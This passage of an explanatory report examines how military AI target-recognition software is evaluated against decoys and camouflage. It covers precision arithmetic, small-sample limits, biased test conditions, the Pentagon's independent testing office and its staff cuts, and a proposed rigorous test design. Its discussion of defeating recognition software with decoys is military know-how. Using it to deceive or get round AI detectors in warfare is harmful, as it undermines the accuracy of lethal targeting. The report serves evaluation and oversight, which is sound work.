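The first three rows use the same detector. Its precision falls from 97% to 30% only because the range contains more objects that it can mistake for targets. Its detection rate stays at 90%, so an organizer who published only that figure would not reveal that most of the reports were of decoys.

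Camouflage lowers precision as well as detection, because it removes eight correct reports and leaves the 42 wrong ones.

The second sensor cuts the number of reports from 52 to 18, which saves analysts' time, and half of the remaining reports are right. But it also rejects one real howitzer, so the system now misses 11 of the 20. A sensor that only checks another sensor's reports cannot find anything the other one missed. To find the howitzers the first sensor missed, the army would have to search the whole range with the second sensor too, and that search would produce more false reports.

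Better decoys undo most of the gain in precision. Precision stays slightly above the detector's 19% because the second sensor still rejects most of the trucks and boulders. If a commander fired at every report in the last row, about three of every four shots would go to the wrong object.

### How little ten clean trials prove

Suppose testers show a detector ten decoys and it rejects them all. A detector that normally accepts 26% of decoys would still have about a 5% chance of rejecting all ten, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten trials without an error therefore rule out only error rates above about 26%. Testers would need 59 trials without an error to bring that limit below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

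These figures assume independent trials. Ten passes over the same inflatable howitzer on the same morning are closer to one trial than to ten, because whatever gave the fake away on the first pass will probably give it away on the others.

A small range can also hide a large difference between two detectors. On the range with 50 other objects, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate would complete about 60% of its runs without a false report, and a detector with a 3% rate would do so in about 22%. One run without a false report would therefore barely distinguish them. With 1,000 other objects, the first detector's precision would be 64% and the second's 38%.

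The detection rate is uncertain too. If the detector found 18 of the 20 howitzers in a single run, its true rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%.

### Conditions that flatter the software

Developers who have worked on a range before have pictures of its sheds, ridges and old wrecks, and can train their software to ignore those features. Drone operators also learn the ground and know where vehicles are likely to be hidden. The false alarm rate then falls on that range, but it may not fall elsewhere.

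The Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets rules for testing AI, addresses part of this problem. Testers must keep a set of test data that developers never see and that shares no examples with the training data. That requirement is weak by itself, since a photograph of the same tank on the same hill a day later would meet it. The manual also calls for examples unlike the training data, which for a tank detector should mean a different range, season or type of vehicle.

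Surrogate targets can make a model's score too low or too high. A model trained on real Russian vehicles may score too low against the Army's altered Bradleys. But training centers presumably use the same surrogates for years, so a model trained on video from past exercises may learn to recognize those particular vehicles and score too high. The 101st Airborne gave its software a similar advantage in Louisiana by scanning Geronimo's parked vehicles before looking for them under nets.

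Range staff keep civilians out for safety, so a test range has few of the delivery trucks, tractors and burned-out cars found in a populated war zone. The example's increase from 50 to 1,000 other objects is modest, because the satellite images searched in the fourth Scarlet Dragon exercise covered 7,200 square kilometers and must have contained far more than 1,000 vehicles and sheds.

Familiar ground, familiar targets and sparse clutter make the algorithm's task easier. Limits on jamming mostly help the equipment around it, such as radios and GPS receivers, but they also help the algorithm indirectly because drones can stay low and send back sharper video. Armies can't jam freely in peacetime because the interference would reach civilian aircraft and phones. Army Times reported that the Army planned to build separate cell and internet networks at its training centers so that both sides could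 attack them without disrupting commercial service.

#### An enemy with no time to learn

A short event gives the opposing force little chance to learn what fools the software. Lieutenant General Milford Beagle, who oversaw the modernization of the training centers, told Army Times that opposing forces adapt when visiting units get equipment that gives them an advantage. A resident opposing force can adapt from one rotation to the next, but it may face a prototype AI model only once, as in the ten days of Capstone 6.

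A German military simulation suggests how much learning could matter. *Are You REDy?*, an article about the simulation, describes drone swarms attacking an automated anti-aircraft gun. The swarms succeeded in 4 of 10 missions when they only flew low and slow, and in 8 of 10 when they had learned to coordinate. The article promotes the simulation and covers air defense, not decoys, so the numbers don't transfer to target recognition. In a long war, developers would learn too, so a fair test would have to let both sides adapt.

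Organizers can also stop an enemy that adapts too well. The same article describes Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million American exercise with more than 13,500 participants. Paul Van Riper, who commanded the enemy force, won major victories in the opening hours, partly through unconventional tactics. The command in charge then reset the exercise and put strict limits on the enemy to ensure the American side succeeded. Restarting may have been reasonable, since thousands of people had come to practice and the exercise had barely begun. The limits on the enemy are harder to defend, because they kept the rest of the exercise from testing the American plan against the opponent who had just beaten it.

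#### Errors that nobody counts

Organizers like to measure speed because the network automatically records when each message is sent and received, but a faster detector would not change any row of the table.

A missed target generates no report, so it is easy to leave out. In the fourth row, staff who checked all 52 reports would learn that 10 were right and 42 were wrong, but not that the detector had missed 10 more howitzers under nets. They would have seen the same reports if the range had held only 10 howitzers and the detector had found them all.

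Most published results come from people who built, bought or used the system. They decide which figures to release and when to invite reporters. This problem is much older than AI. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that in 1986 Congress put the Pentagon's independent test office in charge of live-fire tests after Army officials allegedly misled it about the Bradley's performance.

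Officials do sometimes volunteer bad news, as when Coffman called the Army's recognition software "brittle" and Simpson called an Air Force program "confidently wrong."

### Conditions that make the software look worse

Some conditions lower a score unfairly, and many of them have little to do with the algorithm. Suppose a drone is in the air and connected 60% of the time, and its detector finds 90% of the vehicles the camera sees. The unit will get reports on about 54% of the vehicles it looks for. A second unit, with drones that are always in the air and connected but a detector that finds only 54% of vehicles, would get the same result. A test that scored only the final reports would not show that the first unit needs better radios and the second a better model.

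Heat limited Bennett's drone at Capstone 6, which was an equipment problem. Poor crew training can also make an algorithm look bad, for example if an operator points the camera at the wrong hillside.

An immature prototype may have faults in both its equipment and its algorithm. The algorithm's errors are real, but developers may replace that version within weeks, so published figures, such as Maven's 60% from 2024, go out of date quickly.

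An opposing force that knows its ground is harder for an algorithm to detect, because it knows which woods and gullies hide a vehicle best. A low detection rate against Blackhorse might partly reflect the regiment's long experience of Fort Irwin. The test would still be partly fair, since an army defending its own country would have the same advantage. But the detection rate would be a poor guide to a war in which the enemy was advancing across unfamiliar land.

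Testers can separate the algorithm's failures from other failures by saving the raw video and running it through the detector again later. If the detector finds a howitzer in the saved video but no report reached the firing unit, the fault is probably in the network or the drone's computer. If the detector misses a howitzer that is clearly visible, the algorithm failed. If the howitzer never appears in the video, the drone's camera was not pointed at the right place.

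### What the Pentagon's testers and auditors have found

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is the Pentagon's independent office for judging whether weapons work. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, Congress created it in 1983 because poor testing had repeatedly let underperforming weapons reach the troops. The military services run most operational tests themselves, but DOT&E oversees the major ones and reports to Congress and the defense secretary.

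*Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of DOT&E's March 2026 annual report, recommends that ranges have enough movable, accurate copies of enemy vehicles, with the coatings, camouflage and decoys an enemy would typically use. It also recommends more jammers and radar imitators, and better instruments for recording positions and signals so that analysts can reconstruct what happened. Ranges presumably lack enough of this equipment now.

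The recommendation about decoys appears in a passage on imitating enemy air defenses. The chapter's separate list of land threats has only one entry, on lasers and microwave weapons. The office therefore recognizes the general problem but does not separately list a need for decoys to test ground-target recognition.

The rules for testing AI are stricter than anything described in public accounts of exercises. DOT&E's 2024 manual requires test plans to include precision and recall (the detection rate). Tests of survivability and lethality must cover "evasion," defined as a deliberate attempt to manipulate or deceive an AI system. A decoy aimed at recognition software fits that definition. Testers must also examine whether users notice when a system behaves unexpectedly, which would include labeling an inflatable gun as real with high confidence.

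These rules cover formal operational and live-fire tests, so organizers of demonstrations and training rotations do not have to follow them. The rules also exclude generative AI, including the large language models now used with Maven, until test methods for it mature.

#### The 2025 staff cuts

DOT&E was already struggling with AI before it lost most of its staff. *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) summarizes the office's warning that testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against technologies such as AI and electronic warfare.

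In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorized civilian positions from 126 to 30 and to end contractor support. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of the 126 were filled. Hegseth argued that the office was doing redundant work that no law required, and he expected the cuts to save $300 million a year.

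GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. The remaining staff had taken on more programs, some in fields they did not know well. They also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that electronic warfare was one of the fields where expertise ran short, which matters for any test in which an enemy jams radios or sends false signals.

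GAO reports that the group overseeing land warfare programs fell from 19 positions to 4 and had recovered only to 5 by January 2026, when the whole office had 45. The office oversaw 173 programs in fiscal year 2025, down from 265 the year before. Some of the programs no longer overseen had finished testing, and the Pentagon had canceled or merged others, so the drop in programs overstates the loss of scrutiny.

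Quickly built prototypes get the least oversight. As of February 2026, DOT&E oversaw 15 of roughly 110 programs on the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route for developing and fielding new equipment. DOT&E staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid some required tests. GAO identified this as a risk but did not report any system reaching troops with a flaw that testers had missed.

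DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists neither Maven nor NGC2 among its Army or Pentagon-wide programs. NGC2's absence is understandable because the 4th Infantry Division's first exercise with it began in the last month of that fiscal year. The office may cover Maven in classified work.

Hegseth defended the faster approach in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that troops are safer if they get new equipment sooner. The argument has some force for recognition software, since developers can often fix a weakness by retraining the software, but only after someone has discovered it.

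In December 2025, GAO also recommended that the Pentagon change its test policy to involve testers in planning programs, test in repeated cycles and keep asking the equipment's intended users for their views. The Pentagon fully agreed with 7 of the 13 recommendations. By August 2026 it had not addressed any of them, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026).

### A test that would settle more

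A better test does not need a division. It needs an opposing force with real vehicles and a few dozen decoys, some drones, a unit to operate the software and an evaluator who works for neither the company nor the program. The test could run as follows:

1. A placement team sets out real vehicles, decoys and ordinary clutter. It records the position of every object and gives the record only to the evaluator.
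2. The operators and the company do not know where the decoys are, how many there are or whether a particular run has any. Some runs have none, so that soldiers do not simply learn to distrust everything.
3. The team repeats the search under four conditions: no deception, camouflage only, decoys only, and both together.
4. The evaluator scores the software alone, analysts working alone from the same video, and analysts using the software.
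5. The company keeps the software unchanged through a full set of runs. It may then retrain the model, while the opposing force redesigns its decoys, and the test starts again on different ground.

The four conditions let the evaluator measure how much camouflage and decoys each reduce performance, and whether they reduce it more together. Scoring the analysts separately matters because the software will not be used in combat without them. A poor model may be tolerable if analysts reject most of the decoys that the software labels as targets, but analysts add little protection if they approve whatever it labels.

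Free play is harder to fit in because letting the opposing force choose its own hiding places makes every run different, so a bad score could come from better camouflage nets or a better choice of woodland. But if the evaluator chooses the places, the test measures how the software handles the evaluator's ideas about deception. A sensible evaluation does both, starting with controlled runs to measure the effect of each technique and then giving the opposing force several days to deceive the software however it likes. During free play, the evaluator still needs a record of every vehicle's position, which tracking devices can provide.

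Testers also need to plan how many trials to run. If the detector accepted 32 of 40 decoys, its true acceptance rate could plausibly lie between about 65% and 90%. Roughly 60 independent trials would narrow the uncertainty to about 10 percentage points in each direction, and testers would need about 100 for the same precision if the rate were closer to 50%. To keep the trials reasonably independent, they should spread them over several days, places and types of decoy.

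No test can cover every combination of terrain, weather, sensor and decoy. DOT&E recommends design of experiments, a statistical method in which testers vary several conditions in a planned pattern to learn as much as possible from a limited number of trials. For example, they might fly over two kinds of decoy on snow in the morning and on grass in the afternoon, without testing every combination of decoy, terrain and time of day.

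The evaluator should publish how many real targets, decoys and other objects were on the range, and how many of each the system reported. Readers could then calculate the detection rate and precision. More usefully, they could estimate the precision on a battlefield with a different mix of objects, as the worked example does. A published precision of 64% is hard to interpret without these counts because it depends partly on how many decoys and trucks were on the range.

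### What the test would cost

Decoys are cheap compared with the rest of a live test. The Army's fake Abrams tank cost about $3,500 in the 1990s. The larger expenses are drone flights, realistic enemy vehicles, tracking equipment and, above all, the time of soldiers and range staff. DOT&E notes that safety, security, cost and logistics limit live tests. Controlled runs also take training time from a unit, because searching the same valley 20 times does little to prepare soldiers for war.

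The Army could avoid much of this cost by using rotations that are already scheduled. The opposing force could set out decoys as part of the battle and record their positions, and the visiting unit could save its drone video. Evaluators could then run the video through one or more models without interrupting the training. This would give an estimate of detection rate and precision for little more than the cost of the decoys and the analysts' time, though it would not show how soldiers react to the software's reports during a fight.

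Simulation is even cheaper for some purposes. The German project ran about 1.8 million scenarios in three and a half weeks, which no army could do with real vehicles. Simulated battles are good for exploring tactics, such as where to put decoys and how many to use. They are weaker evidence of how well AI recognizes decoys, because a computer-generated decoy has only the flaws its programmer thought to include. DOT&E wants testers to check simulations' predictions against physical tests, so some live trials would still be necessary.

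### The case for secrecy

An army has good reason to hide the details of such a test. If an enemy learned that a particular net defeated an American detector, or that the detector could not tell one type of inflatable launcher from a real one, the enemy would buy more of those nets or launchers. Learning of a poor score could also encourage an enemy to attack, and learning of a good one might prompt it to improve its decoys before a war.

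The Pentagon has extended this argument to nearly all its public test results. By July 31, 2026, it had removed 25 years of DOT&E's annual reports from public view. Officials told Responsible Statecraft that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles." That concern is realistic because AI is good at collecting small details from thousands of pages.

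Removing reports that have been public for years does little to keep them from foreign intelligence services, which have had plenty of time to copy them. Many of the files also remained available to anyone who had the direct link. Federal law requires DOT&E to give Congress an unclassified version of its annual report, and the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, points to a second law that requires the Pentagon to post such reports online.

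The Pentagon has restricted these reports before. Tom Christie, who directed the test office from 2001 to 2005, described the thinking behind an earlier removal as "why advertise that our weapons don't work," according to the Center for Public Integrity. Christie wanted the reports back online and noted that the law lets the office put sensitive material in a classified version. In early 2022, Breaking Defense reported that the office had withheld information on 22 programs from its public report, including everything about the performance of a troubled Marine Corps helicopter.

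A test of recognition software could use the same division. The classified version would describe the decoys, the sensors, the model and the conditions in which it failed. The public version would give only the six totals, perhaps a year late, after the developers had retrained the model. The totals would show a foreign army roughly how often decoys had worked against an old version, but not which decoys to build. Russia already sends large numbers of decoys at Ukraine, so it would probably not need an American test to know that they are worthwhile.

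Secrecy also harms the military. If only the program's sponsors and their superiors see the results, few of them will have any reason to press for changes after a bad score. Giving the full classified results to DOT&E, GAO and the congressional defense committees would reduce that problem without revealing anything to an enemy. The public would still have to trust the judgment of these bodies, which is harder when DOT&E has five positions for land warfare.
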